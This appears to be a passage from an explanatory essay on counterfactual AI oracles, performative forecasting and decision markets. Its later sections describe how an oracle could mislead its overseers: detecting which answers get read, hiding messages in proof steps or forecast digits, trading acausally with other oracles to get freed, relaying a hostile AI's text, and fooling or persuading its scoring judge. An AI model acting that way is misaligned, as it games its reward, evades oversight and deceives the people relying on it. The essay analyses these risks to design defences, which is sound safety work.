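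If a program carries out the decision automatically, no one has a chance to refuse. *Futard.io and the Futarchy Bet* (Sawinyh, 2026) describes a platform that locks investors' money in a program on a blockchain and uses prediction markets to govern how a new venture spends it. Such a program could carry out a random rejection by not releasing the money. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that proposers can exploit markets based on a token's price, and that a robust version can't yet run without human reviewers. Those reviewers could also block a random decision they disliked. Most actions also aren't payments, and a program can't stop the manager from hiring A and then giving A nothing to do.

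Software already runs the oracle's protocol, so the main risk is that whoever controls the computer could copy the answer from its memory. Encrypting the answer helps only if Alice doesn't have the key.

The draw can be delegated to somebody with no stake in the decision. Under the 0.1% proposal, an independent body would ideally set the probability of each action in the random cases. That body could give a terrible idea a very small probability, as long as the market's prices didn't influence that probability. It would also stop the decision maker from splitting a favourite action into two nearly identical ones to double its chance. In the manager's case, the delegate needs the authority to hire as well as to draw. But no delegate can bind people outside the organisation. As one commenter noted, a person who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple sue at random.

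For the oracle, the delegate would be a custodian who holds the key to the erased answers. Alice could divide the key between two custodians, so that both are needed to open an answer. If each would independently give in 1% of the time, the leak rate is 0.01%, and the best report for the bank is practically 0.2. If the release message were worth a million, she would need four custodians. Four would be enough only if they acted independently, and in a banking crisis they would all have the same reason to look.

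## Does the answer describe the world in which it is read?

Suppose everybody keeps every promise, so nobody opens an erased answer and the oracle learns to report exactly 0.2 for the bank. When Alice reads this figure in an ordinary episode and publishes it, the depositors react, and the bank fails with probability 0.26. The oracle made no mistake, because 0.2 is the probability of failure when nobody reads its answer.

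Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because people who ask an oracle a question already know that they will read the answer, so the premise that nobody learns it is false from the start. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a different world from the one in which they read it. Heitzig also rejects treating an oracle's influence as a fault to fix, because people consult an oracle to learn something and act on it.

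For the bank, the error is only six percentage points, and Alice can correct for it using her records of the read episodes, in which 26% of banks failed after she published 0.2. The correction gives the oracle no bad incentive as long as she never uses those records to reward it or to choose between oracles. But she can't publish the corrected figure, because depositors who read 0.26 would raise the risk to about 0.31. Past records also only help with the kinds of question that come up often.

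### Warnings

A warning should describe the world in which nobody reads it, because its readers want to prevent what the oracle predicts. In the Covid-19 case that Boeken and colleagues describe, a forecast above one half leads to social distancing, which prevents the wave. Suppose that policy makers would do nothing without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle then reports that the wave is certain, the policy makers order distancing, and no wave comes. The forecast was completely wrong about the world in which they read it, but they learned from it what they needed to know, which was what would happen if they did nothing.

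A forecaster who had to be right about the world in which the forecast is read couldn't give this warning, because no forecast in this case is self-consistent. A more gradual reaction by the policy makers would not help much. If they ordered distancing with a probability equal to the forecast q, a wave would come with probability 1 − q, so the only self-consistent forecast would be 0.5. Publishing that forecast would lead to a wave half the time, whereas Alice would prevent the wave by publishing the counterfactual answer of 1.

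The warning works only if people take no precautions in erased episodes. Suppose the health ministry has its own model and would order distancing even without the oracle's forecast. The oracle then predicts a world with distancing and reports no wave. If the ministry cancels the distancing because of this forecast, the wave comes. The ministry should ask for one forecast with distancing and one without. However, the oracle has a reason to be honest about both only if the ministry sometimes picks its policy at random after an erasure, as with the hospital's treatments.

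For reasons unrelated to danger, Alice may also want a prediction about the world in which nobody reads the answer. Armstrong once held a contest for the best questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work by asking what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for suggestions of this kind. For example, Alice could ask for the report that a research team would finish in a year if nobody read the oracle's answer. Once she has the report, the team may never write it, so the prediction wouldn't come true, but Alice would lose nothing.

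### Which answers survive being read

Many questions avoid the objection because the answer can't affect the outcome. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't change the chance of rain. For other questions, forecasters can sometimes reduce the answer's effect by looking less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Bracher and colleagues (2021), who kept their Covid-19 forecasts to short periods, over which unexpected changes in health policy would probably make little difference.

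In other cases the answer does affect the outcome, but the best answer stays the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving". They introduce the term for their low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a list of answers that includes a blank, and whose choice people always read. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would earn the most if people read a blank is also the one that earns the most when people read the oracle's choice. The low-bandwidth oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would.

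In one of their examples, the oracle names the company, from a list of n, whose shares it expects to perform best over the next week. It earns a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1) if that company finishes in place r, so first place earns 1 and last place earns 0. Suppose that three shares would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle left its answer blank, and that investors add one percentage point to the rise of whichever share it names. Naming the first share then earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0, so the first share is the best answer whether or not anyone reads it.

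If investors add three points instead, naming the second share makes it rise by 6% and overtake the first. Naming either share now earns 1, so the question is no longer top answer preserving. An oracle rewarded in episodes where people read its answer can therefore choose which share wins. A counterfactual oracle still names the first share, which then rises by 8% and wins. For a counterfactual oracle, it is enough that the best hidden answer remains the best after people have read it.

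Other questions fail even this weaker test. Suppose Route A would take 30 minutes and Route B 40 minutes if drivers heard no forecast, and naming either route on the radio adds 15 minutes to it. The counterfactual oracle names Route A, and the drivers who follow its advice take 45 minutes. Naming Route B would be worse, because they would then take 55 minutes. But a single driver who asks in private gets good advice, so whether the hidden answer misleads can depend on how many people read it as well as on the question.

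### Asking for a forecast that stays true

The obvious alternative is to ask for a self-consistent forecast. Heitzig recounts that in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, as well as Simon, answered Morgenstern's pessimism about public forecasts by showing that self-consistent ones can exist. Both proofs use a theorem by Brouwer, which guarantees at least one such forecast if the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast. If the slope of this response also stays below 1 everywhere, there is exactly one, as in the bank example. The theorem doesn't apply to the original Covid-19 case, because the policy makers' reaction jumps at one half.

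Accuracy of this kind can be expensive. Publishing 0.5 instead of 0.2 removes the six-point error, but it raises the bank's chance of failure from 26% to 50%. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, forecasters can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, however much the predictions influence those events, but such predictions are often undesirable. (The standard of accuracy there must be looser than exact self-consistency, since the Covid-19 case has no self-consistent forecast.)

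It is also hard to reward a forecaster for being self-consistent. Chan found that on yes-or-no questions an additional penalty for detected misreports does not make the honest report optimal, except possibly when the probability is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on how far the highest-scoring report can be from the truth. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, write q for that report, p for the probability that it brings about, and L for the largest slope of the reaction. Then

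|q − p| ≤ L · |q − 0.5|

and, if L is below 1 and q* is the self-consistent forecast,

|q − q*| ≤ L/(1 − L) · |q − 0.5|.

With a slope of 0.25 and a self-consistent forecast of 0.6, the best report is 0.65. It is 0.0375 from p and 0.05 from q*, exactly the limits in each case. For the bank, the second limit is 2 when the forecaster reports 1, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. So when influence is strong, a regulator has almost no assurance that the report is near the self-consistent forecast.

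In their simulations with five outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the self-consistent one was 0.152, and the middle half of cases fell between 0.044 and 0.210. The distance depended slightly more on how far the self-consistent forecast was from giving every outcome an equal chance than on how strongly the forecast influenced events.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove all of the error, but what remains may be small. When influence is weak, the proven lower bound is only about 0.013 times the slope, though the true minimum may be larger.

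Boeken and colleagues get around these limits by changing what the forecaster pays for. They would charge only for misreporting, (q − p)², and not for the event's unpredictability. Nobody knows p, but the scorer can estimate the charge from several independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, the estimate is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

which equals (q − p)² on average for any n of at least 2. If the regulator publishes one forecast for several similar banks, announcing 1 now costs the forecaster 0.01 on average and announcing 0.5 costs nothing. A single bank gives the regulator only one outcome, however, and banks caught in the same panic don't fail independently.

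### Choosing among several true answers

A forecaster with this improved reward may still have several self-consistent answers. In the curved bank run, the forecaster loses nothing on average by announcing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so it can decide whether there is a run. Ordinary scoring rules also influence this choice. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule never gives the highest score to a self-consistent forecast that lies between others, so the forecaster would avoid 0.6 and prefer 0.1 or 0.9.

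They suggest using such a system only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. Developers can instead rely on gradual retraining, but then the forecast the system settles on depends on where training starts. In the curved bank run, a first forecast slightly below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and one slightly above 0.6 drifts up to 0.9. A run may still harm depositors even though the system does not aim for one.

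Heitzig thinks it is dangerous to give an oracle any freedom to choose among self-consistent answers, because a capable system could learn to use that freedom to favour certain outcomes, such as worlds that are easier to predict. Heitzig would therefore have the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that designers fix in advance.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

The rule starts from a reaction function f, where f(C) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces a set C of probabilities. A set with one member is an ordinary forecast, so for the bank f({q}) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The empty set means that the oracle gives no answer, and f(∅) is the baseline, 0.2 for the bank.

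Heitzig wants the answer to stay correct however people use it. Readers who hear that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.5 might settle on part of that range and act as if it were the whole answer. The set should contain every probability that could result from this, and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A weaker condition, that f(C) is in C, would not pick out a single answer. In the curved bank run, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and do not overlap, so the oracle could still choose between them. The range from 0 to 1 also always satisfies it, but is uninformative.

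Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C can never remove anything from F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of the unchanged sets is contained in all the others. The oracle reports this smallest set, called the least fixed point. It always includes the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the announcement has no effect on the event, the set contains only the correct probability.

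The least fixed point can be a scatter of separate points, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. Write g(p) for the reaction to the single number p. Heitzig's interval theorem has two conditions:

- The function g is continuous and never falls as p rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it. Heitzig calls this the no-overshoot condition.

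The oracle then only needs to start at the baseline a and calculate g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. The sequence approaches a self-consistent value, and the oracle's answer is the interval between the baseline and that value.

If Alice kept consulting a new oracle after each erasure, she would get the sequence of forecasts 0.2, 0.26, 0.308, 0.346 and so on for the bank, approaching 0.5. If both conditions hold, the answer is [0.2, 0.5], which runs from the counterfactual forecast to the self-consistent one. The table compares the results of different announcements, assuming that depositors react to the middle of a range.

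| What depositors read | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| 0.2, the counterfactual forecast | 0.26 |
| 0.2 to 0.5, Heitzig's interval | 0.38 |
| 0.5, the self-consistent forecast | 0.50 |
| 1, one of the two forecasts with the lowest expected squared error | 0.90 |

The interval is correct about the world in which depositors read it, since 0.38 lies inside it, but it does the bank more harm than the counterfactual forecast does. Heitzig would accept this, because the aim is to remove the oracle's choice but not its influence. The no-overshoot condition could also fail in a real bank run. If the interval's vagueness alarms depositors more than a plain forecast of 0.5 would, the bank's risk could rise above the top of the interval.

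Warnings violate the first condition, because a higher forecast makes the event less likely. In the gradual Covid-19 case, the baseline is 1 and g(p) = 1 − p. The answer must include 1, so it must also include the reaction to 1, which is 0. The smallest interval containing both is [0, 1], so the policy makers learn nothing from the oracle's answer, whereas they would learn from the counterfactual oracle's answer that they will have a wave unless they act.

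### The startup and its missing futures

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, which affects how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, but 0.8 is unstable, so a forecast slightly above or below it leads away from it. Without an answer, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. An answer that gives a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the probability of success back towards 0.4.

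The smallest set that satisfies Heitzig's equation contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. It includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The baseline is below the unstable value of 0.8, so the sequence of reactions falls from 0.40 to 0.31 and 0.27 and ends at 0.1. The set has gaps because the founder's dislike of ambiguity violates the no-overshoot condition. If she reacted only to the middle of each range, the interval theorem would apply and give [0.1, 0.4].

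Heitzig argues that interval answers can leave out the higher values because someone who starts at the baseline and asks repeatedly would never reach them. But the founder might want to know that a confident forecast would give her a 90% chance of success. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the startup, this variant reports the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, after which she succeeds with probability 0.41. The designers have to choose between the two versions, but they can do so before anyone asks a question.

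The interval can also be very sensitive to the baseline. Suppose the founder reacts only to the middle of a range. The answer is then [0.1, 0.79] with a baseline of 0.79 and [0.81, 0.9] with a baseline of 0.81, so an error of two percentage points in the baseline could turn a gloomy answer into a hopeful one.

### What the system needs to know

The method gives the right set only if the system has the correct f, which specifies what would happen after every answer it might give, including those it never gives. Under the interval theorem it needs only the baseline and the reactions to a sequence of single forecasts, but someone still has to check that the two conditions hold. Erased episodes could supply the baseline, provided that people behave the same when an answer is hidden as they would if the oracle had declined to answer. Read episodes show how people react to the answers the oracle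 publishes.

Heitzig suggests training a neural network to estimate f and leaving the choice of answer to a separate, fixed search procedure. Training would reward the network only for accurate estimates, not for which set the search selects. This also avoids the difficulty of scoring a set of probabilities, since each estimate is a single number. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, similarly has its predictor treat a published answer as set from outside.

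Heitzig leaves open how to estimate f for announcements that nobody makes, whose outcomes are never observed. The project manager has the same problem with a developer who never gets the job. If the network estimates that a forecast of 0.9 would cause a bank run, and the oracle never publishes 0.9, no outcome can show that the estimate is wrong. A dishonest network could therefore use these untested estimates to change the reported set, even though it cannot influence the rule that selects the set. To test the estimates, the regulator would have to publish some forecasts at random, including forecasts of 0.9 for banks that were otherwise likely to survive.

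## What can still shape the answers that people read?

Suppose that Alice never opens a hidden answer or repeats a question, and that she wants a prediction about the unread world. The answers she reads can still go wrong in seven ways. Some require only a careless question or a second oracle, while others require a hostile AI, meaning one that pursues its own aims against people's interests and is capable enough to succeed. Readers raised several of these problems in 2019 when discussing Armstrong's *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle.

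### Recognising the episodes that count

If an oracle has information showing that people will read its answer, it gets the same reward whatever it writes, so any other tendency it has can determine what Alice reads. The oracle must have this information before it answers. It can't come from the draw, which happens afterward, but Alice might reveal it by always exempting urgent questions or by stopping the draws once she thinks the oracle is accurate.

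An imperfect clue leaves the best answer unchanged but reduces the expected penalty for dishonesty. If the erasure rate is 1% and the oracle has a clue that is right 90% of the time, the chance of erasure is still about 0.11% when the clue points to a read episode, so the honest forecast of 0.2 for the bank still has the best expected score. A false alarm of 1 adds 0.64 to the expected squared error in an erased episode, which is an average penalty of 0.0064 without the clue and about 0.0007 with it. Both penalties are small, so rare erasures mainly protect Alice from an oracle whose only goal is its score. An oracle with a modest second goal might ignore them.

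Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models can often tell when somebody is testing them. Training may also leave signs that the models can detect. LawZero's *Research* page describes experiments in which models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected changes to their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

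Suppose the oracle's developers use dropout when they train it on a hidden question, but not when it first answers. The network could learn to be accurate only when it detects dropout. The developers can prevent this by running the network the same way both times. They should also track the scores of the original stored answers, because a network that had learned this would do well during training while its stored answers stayed poor. Tracking these scores won't catch a clue that appears in only a few episodes, for the same reason that random erasure misses rare failures.

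### Equally good answers

Unlike the bank question, some questions have many best answers. One contest participant pointed out that a valid mathematical proof can hide a message in unnecessary steps. A report with 100 places where either of two words would work equally well has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, enough to hide a 100-bit message. A forecast can also hide a message in the later digits of a probability. Changing the digits after the fourth decimal place adds less than 0.00000001 to the expected squared error, and 1,000 further digits could hold about 400 characters of text.

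The score doesn't decide which version Alice reads, so something else must. It may be a harmless quirk of training, and a random choice would almost never produce a particular 100-bit message. The danger comes from a second aim that breaks ties. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that answers each question as well as it can, but chooses between equally good answers by how they affect its accuracy on later questions. Such an oracle might steer Alice towards asking many easy questions, or towards asking none if its aim were to keep its total error low. They think training is unlikely to produce this kind of oracle, but they can't rule it out.

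The best remedy is to leave fewer ties between answers. If Alice accepts only whole percentages, the oracle has 101 possible answers and almost no room for a message. For proofs, a participant suggested accepting only the shortest one. The oracle would also have to submit a second proof that no shorter one exists, which a program would check without showing it to people. If several proofs are equally short, a fixed alphabetical order can decide between them. Reports in ordinary language have no such standard form.

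### Other oracles that people still read

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody sees its answer but people do see the other oracle's.

Suppose that two companies run separate oracles that forecast the bank's failure. Each has an erasure rate of 1%, and the draws are independent. When the first oracle's answer stays hidden, depositors still read the second oracle's forecast, q, 99% of the time. The first oracle therefore learns to report

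0.01 · 0.2 + 0.99 · (0.1 + 0.8q).

If both oracles learn this way, their forecasts settle where this equals q, at about 0.486. This is close to the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 and far from the 0.2 that each company wanted. When depositors read this forecast, the bank fails 49% of the time, compared with 26% after a forecast of 0.2. Neither oracle had an incentive to frighten depositors. Each accurately predicted its own erased episodes, which included the other oracle's influence.

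This route requires only two or more oracles whose answers affect the same outcome, and no unusual motive or ability. As Rubi and Johannes observe, removing one oracle from a large group changes very little, so a counterfactual oracle there makes much the same predictions as an ordinary one. If several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the curved bank run, the group might settle on a harmful one.

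The natural remedy is a shared draw that hides every oracle's answer at once. In the bank example, both oracles would then report 0.2. But all the answers have to stay hidden until the outcome is known. If the oracles forecast a month ahead, an erasure rate of 1% hides their answers in about one month out of every 100, or once every eight years. Every score would come from that month, so an unusual month would distort all the oracles' scores together. Forecasts from the month before might also still be affecting people.

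A separate shared draw for each topic would work better. Companies could agree on a formula that combines a public lottery number with each bank's name to choose which banks get no forecasts that month. With 1,000 banks and a rate of 1%, about ten banks would go without forecasts every month, and the oracles would learn much faster. This works if the banks' fates are largely independent, but it fails in a general panic, when a forecast for one bank frightens another's depositors. It also requires competing companies to give up their forecasts at the same time, though each would profit from secretly keeping its own.

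The companies would also have to agree on what counts as an oracle. Rubi and Johannes point out that ordinary trading software can already produce self-fulfilling predictions, and so can people without software. The draw doesn't need to suppress all of these predictions, since a bank regulator may well want a forecast for a world that still has newspapers and analysts. But an analyst who repeats last week's oracle forecast brings back the influence that the draw was supposed to remove.

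An oracle could instead predict a world where nobody reads any oracle. A reader suggested something similar in *Oracle paper*, the forum thread where Armstrong announced the paper's draft. The oracle would assume that all its future answers would stay hidden, so that Alice could safely ask again. Armstrong replied that the probability of n hidden answers in a row is εⁿ, which is one in a million for three answers if each has a 1% chance of being hidden. By then Alice would probably be very frustrated, and her frustration would be part of the world the oracle predicts.

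Rubi and Johannes see a similar problem with predicting a world that has no oracle. People in that world would still want an answer, so they might build an oracle to get one. To rule that out, the predicting oracle would have to assume that nobody can build oracles, and developers cannot produce episodes in which that is true.

### Answers as evidence about other oracles

A second oracle can also cause trouble, even if neither oracle's answer physically affects the other's. If two copies of a program receive the same question, each copy's answer is strong evidence of what the other's will be. A system that reasons causally considers only what its answer will bring about, while one that reasons acausally also considers what its answer shows about the choices of similar systems.

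A reply in *Oracle paper* applies this to messages that would lead people to free an oracle, which could then help the others. The oracle may believe that

P(another oracle sent such a message | this one sends it) > P(another oracle sent such a message).

If so, sending the message makes the oracle more confident that help will arrive before its own episode ends. The message doesn't cause that help, and rewarding each episode separately doesn't remove the incentive to send it.

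According to *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, two counterfactual oracles are enough for acausal trade to shape the answers people read. Each oracle's answer contains a hidden design for an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. If the first oracle's answer stays hidden and people read the second's, they build the AI, which then arranges a perfect score for the first. Each oracle's message helps only the other oracle, so a causal reasoner has no reason to send it, but an acausal reasoner may treat the two messages as an exchange.

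The bank example shows how much the oracles could gain from such an exchange. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16. Suppose that both oracles send the message instead of a forecast, that a message people read always reduces the other oracle's error to 0, and that each oracle's error is 1 if nobody reads either answer. With independent draws at a rate of 1%, each oracle's expected error is then 0.01. With a shared draw, people read both answers or neither, so the expected error is 1, which is worse than that of an honest forecast.

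However, a shared draw helps only if the oracle believes in it. Commenters on the same post noted that even a single oracle might suspect that others exist. If the oracle replaces its forecast with a message, it gains only if it thinks there is at least an 85% chance that a partner with a separate draw exists. If it hides the message after the fourth decimal place, the forecast barely changes, so the oracle gains even if it puts that chance at about one in 16 million. Rounding the forecasts is therefore a better defence than trying to convince the oracle that it is alone.

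Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal reasoners, but no test on ordinary training questions could confirm this. The outcome of those questions is the same whatever the oracle answers, so a clever acausal reasoner would behave just like a causal one. They would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every connection between its answer and the world, but they don't know how to train one.

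The exchange is also demanding, because each oracle must work out how the other reasons and write a message that changes what people do, and the resulting AI must act before the outcome is known. One commenter thought the last step was unnecessary, because a persuasive enough argument might get people to give the oracles a perfect score by hand.

Another commenter described a similar failure that doesn't involve acausal reasoning. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. Suppose both sets of numbers encode the same hostile AI. In each simulated world, people decode the other oracle's numbers and build the AI, which then makes prices or harvests match the predictions. Both predictions are then correct, but so are many harmless pairs of predictions. The commenter, who admitted to being unsure, gave no reason why the oracles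 would arrive at this pair.

### A hostile AI in the unread world

Suppose that Alice asks for the report her research team would write over the next year if nobody read the oracle's answer, and that in that case a hostile AI would have a 1% chance of taking over before the year ends. The AI could then write the report itself. The oracle, which is designed only to predict accurately, might give Alice this text when she does read its answer. If she follows the report's advice, she could help create the same AI much sooner.

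Participants raised this problem against several entries in *Contest*. One entry asked the oracle for the most useful message people would want to send a week into the past. Its author realised that a hostile AI could write that message, and that a series of oracles could pass it back from decades in the future. The pause after each erasure breaks the series, but an AI that arises within a single oracle's forecasting period can still send a message back.

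The size of the risk depends on how Alice phrases the question. If the oracle picks a report at random, in proportion to how likely each one is, she reads the AI's text 1% of the time. If the oracle names the single most likely report, the risk can be far greater. A human team might write any of a million reports, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI would always write the same text, that text has a probability of 1%, so the oracle names it. Yes-or-no questions are much safer. An AI with a 1% chance of controlling the bank's fate could only move the forecast from 0.2 to somewhere between 0.198 and 0.208.

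The AI might not bother to write the report. In its own world it has already taken over, and nobody there will read the oracle's answer. Writing the report takes some effort and might reveal the AI's plans too early, while all the benefit goes to a similar AI in a world where the draw went the other way. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI would therefore write it only if it were the kind of agent that pays in a problem called counterfactual mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger tosses a coin, which lands tails, and asks you for $100. The stranger explains that on heads you would have received $10,000, but only if you were the kind of person who pays on tails.

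Paying now only loses $100, but anyone choosing a policy before the toss would choose to pay. An AI that cares only about the world it is in would not write the message, but one that follows the policy it would have chosen before the draw might well write it. At an erasure rate of 1%, the read world is 99 times as likely as the unread one, so such an AI would accept a loss in the unread world of up to 99 times the gain in the read one. Rarer erasures raise that limit. The loss may also be tiny for an AI that already controls everything.

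Alice's simplest defence is to forecast over shorter periods. A 1% chance of a takeover per year is about 0.003% per day. For a question about what people will write, she can also choose authors in a secure private group, which a hostile AI would find harder to infiltrate than a public forum. Neither defence helps much if a takeover is likely soon. One participant added that the danger grows if AI safety research comes to rely on oracles, because people have to manage without the oracles' help in the world where the answers go unread.

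Another entry would have a program read the messages in Alice's place. The oracle predicts 100 possible messages, and the program publishes only a statistic, such as how many of them sound panicked, after adding random noise. With the noise, changing one message alters the probability of any published result by at most 1%. If a hostile AI wrote ten of the messages, it could alter those probabilities by only about 10%. This method comes from research on protecting medical and other private data, and it works for counts and averages but would turn a research report into nonsense.

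### Fooling the automatic judge

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim the oracle is safe provided that nothing can manipulate the system that scores hidden answers. For the bank, that system only has to look up one fact and square a difference. Scoring text is harder. Wei Dai's contest entry asked the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI alignment forum, and proposed using a machine learning model to measure how similar the predictions were to the real posts. But if the oracle found a text that the model rated as similar to everything, it would give that text in every episode, including those where Alice reads the answer. Wei Dai suggested using a simpler measure of similarity in that case, though it may miss much of what makes a post good.

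People can also become part of the judging by accident. In an entry by Evan Hubinger, a person answers the question after an erasure and may consult the oracle on smaller questions along the way. A program then compares the person's answer with the hidden one. A commenter noted that the oracle could answer every question with an argument so convincing that the person repeats it word for word, which would make the person's answer match the hidden one.

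The oracle could instead be rewarded only when all the smaller answers stay hidden too, but then people would have to answer every question themselves. That would be 88,573 questions if each one leads to three smaller ones for ten levels. Wei Dai concluded that it would make more sense to ask the oracle what people would write after thinking for a while on their own.

Judging also fails when a disaster destroys the records. Suppose the bank would fail in 20 of 100 hidden episodes, and in five of those the crisis would be so severe that the source of the outcome data disappears. The automatic system then records 15 failures and 80 survivals, so the oracle learns to report 15/95, or about 16%, instead of 20%. Alice can fix this by counting a missing record as a failure, as long as the automatic system survives. If the disaster destroys that system as well, the oracle learns nothing from that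 episode. Several contest entries asked for warnings of disasters or serious crimes, and their author admitted that the oracle would miss any that disabled it or its scoring system, which could give users a false sense of security.

### True answers that do harm

An honest oracle with a perfect judge can still cause harm. The bank's risk rises when depositors read the correct forecast, although nobody intended this and the oracle gains nothing from it.

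The harm can be much worse when the answer is a set of instructions. One contest entry proposed giving an oracle a list of elements and compounds and asking it for a recipe for a new material, using up to seven of them in stated percentages. People would make the material and auction the patent, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. A commenter suggested that the best answer to the question as posed might be a recipe for something obviously very dangerous, because governments would bid to keep it from each other.

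No scoring rule can prevent this, because the oracle is doing what Alice asked. Before she asks, she has to consider what people would do with each plausible answer, and perhaps limit who may read it. Asking for a report that people would have written anyway offers some protection, since they would probably have made any dangerous discovery in it without the oracle. But the oracle's report might bring the discovery forward by a year, and people might have needed that year to prepare.

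### Limiting the number of possible answers

Alice always reads the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, but the oracle may choose only from a list of answers that she considers safe. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. Alice could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit every shorter message.

The low-bandwidth oracle may still prefer an answer that makes itself come true. The list only limits the damage such a choice can do. Suppose that acting on any one answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if a hostile AI picks the worst answer on the list, the chance is no more than the number of answers divided by a million. That is about 0.003% for 32 answers (5 bits of information) and 0.1% for 1,024 answers (10 bits). At 20 bits, the list has over a million answers, so the calculated limit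 exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

Alice can also limit a counterfactual oracle to a short list of answers. The erasures remove its incentive to influence her, and the list limits any influence that could still reach her by other means. With only a few possible answers, the oracle has little freedom to choose between equally good ones, and a hostile AI in the unread world can't send Alice a page of instructions. One contest entry combined counterfactual oracles with decision markets. After an erasure, people draw an answer from the list at random and act on it, and the oracle gets that answer's score if it had picked the same one. This draw is the random action of a decision market. The entry gave an infinite penalty for a mismatch, which would make every answer equally bad for the oracle, but a score of zero for a mismatch and a positive score for a match would work.

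A short list doesn't remove all the danger. Contest participants described a milder form of the hostile AI problem for a low-bandwidth oracle that recommends a course of action. If one option would stop a hostile AI, the oracle may recommend another, because the AI could reward it after taking over. Even an honest answer can cause harm. A recipe with seven ingredients chosen from 1,000, and a whole percentage for each, takes roughly 100 bits, which is far too little for a persuasive essay but enough to describe something dangerous.

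Asking many questions also weakens the limit. Suppose Alice trusts any message of up to 5 bits, but her question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. She could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Splitting the answer is safe only if Alice can check and reward the first half before she asks for the second. A single oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions could also send a long message in harmless pieces.

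### Which of these dangers are the most realistic?

The table starts with the danger that needs the weakest assumption. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the last two rows.

| What shapes the answer | What it requires | Is a decision market also at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A true answer does harm | Users who don't foresee the consequences | Yes |
| People read other oracles | Two oracles that affect the same outcome and have separate draws | Hardly |
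| The judge makes mistakes | A flaw in the judge that the oracle can find, or lost records | Yes, more seriously |
| The oracle recognises read episodes | An early clue and some other influence on unscored answers | Yes, if traders can foresee the draw |
| Several answers score equally well | Room for a message and a second aim | Only slightly, if every action has a real chance |
| A hostile AI controls the unread outcome | A takeover within the forecasting period, by an AI that will pay to help another world | Only through people who can influence the outcome |
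| The oracle treats its answer as evidence | Acausal reasoning, similar oracles and a message that works | Traders can simply make an agreement |

Other forecasts are much less of a problem for the project manager than for Alice, because the manager wants to know how developer A would do in the actual world, where other people publish forecasts too. Alice wants to know what would happen without her oracle's influence, and a second oracle can bring that influence back.

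A dishonest judge is a greater threat to the manager, because a share in A's success pays $20 if A has a 5% chance of getting the job and $1,000 if the chance is 0.1%. Once the draw has picked A, a trader with many shares has a strong reason to bribe the judge who records whether A finished on time. Foreseeing the draw would be just as profitable, since a trader could buy shares in A for 60 cents knowing that each might soon pay $20.

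In the contest discussion, Paul Christiano objected to arguing that a model will have some property because that property earns a high reward. He wanted to know which models training would actually find. His objection makes the acausal exchange look less likely, since nobody has shown that training favours oracles that reason that way. But it also weakens the main argument for counterfactual oracles. Christiano's example of bad reasoning was the claim that a model won't produce manipulative answers because they don't help it get a high reward.

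## Can the unseen case be computed or avoided instead of sampled?

Alice has to leave some of her oracle's answers unread to keep it honest, and the project manager has to make some bad hires for the same reason. Several designs try to avoid these drawbacks. For oracles, a model of the world calculates what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. For decision markets, the payments change so that the manager no longer has to hire the worse-looking developer now and then.

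### Two copies of the world

A causal influence diagram shows the variables in a problem, with arrows from causes to effects, squares for a system's decisions and diamonds for its rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to compare proposals for safe AI. If a path of arrows runs from the system's decision through some part of the world to its reward, the system may gain by influencing that part.

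Ordinary supervised learning has no such path, because the system's answer doesn't affect the label. It appears when a system predicts share prices and its reward depends on prices after traders have seen the prediction. If the system predicts that a share will be worthless in a week and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt, which would earn the system its full reward.

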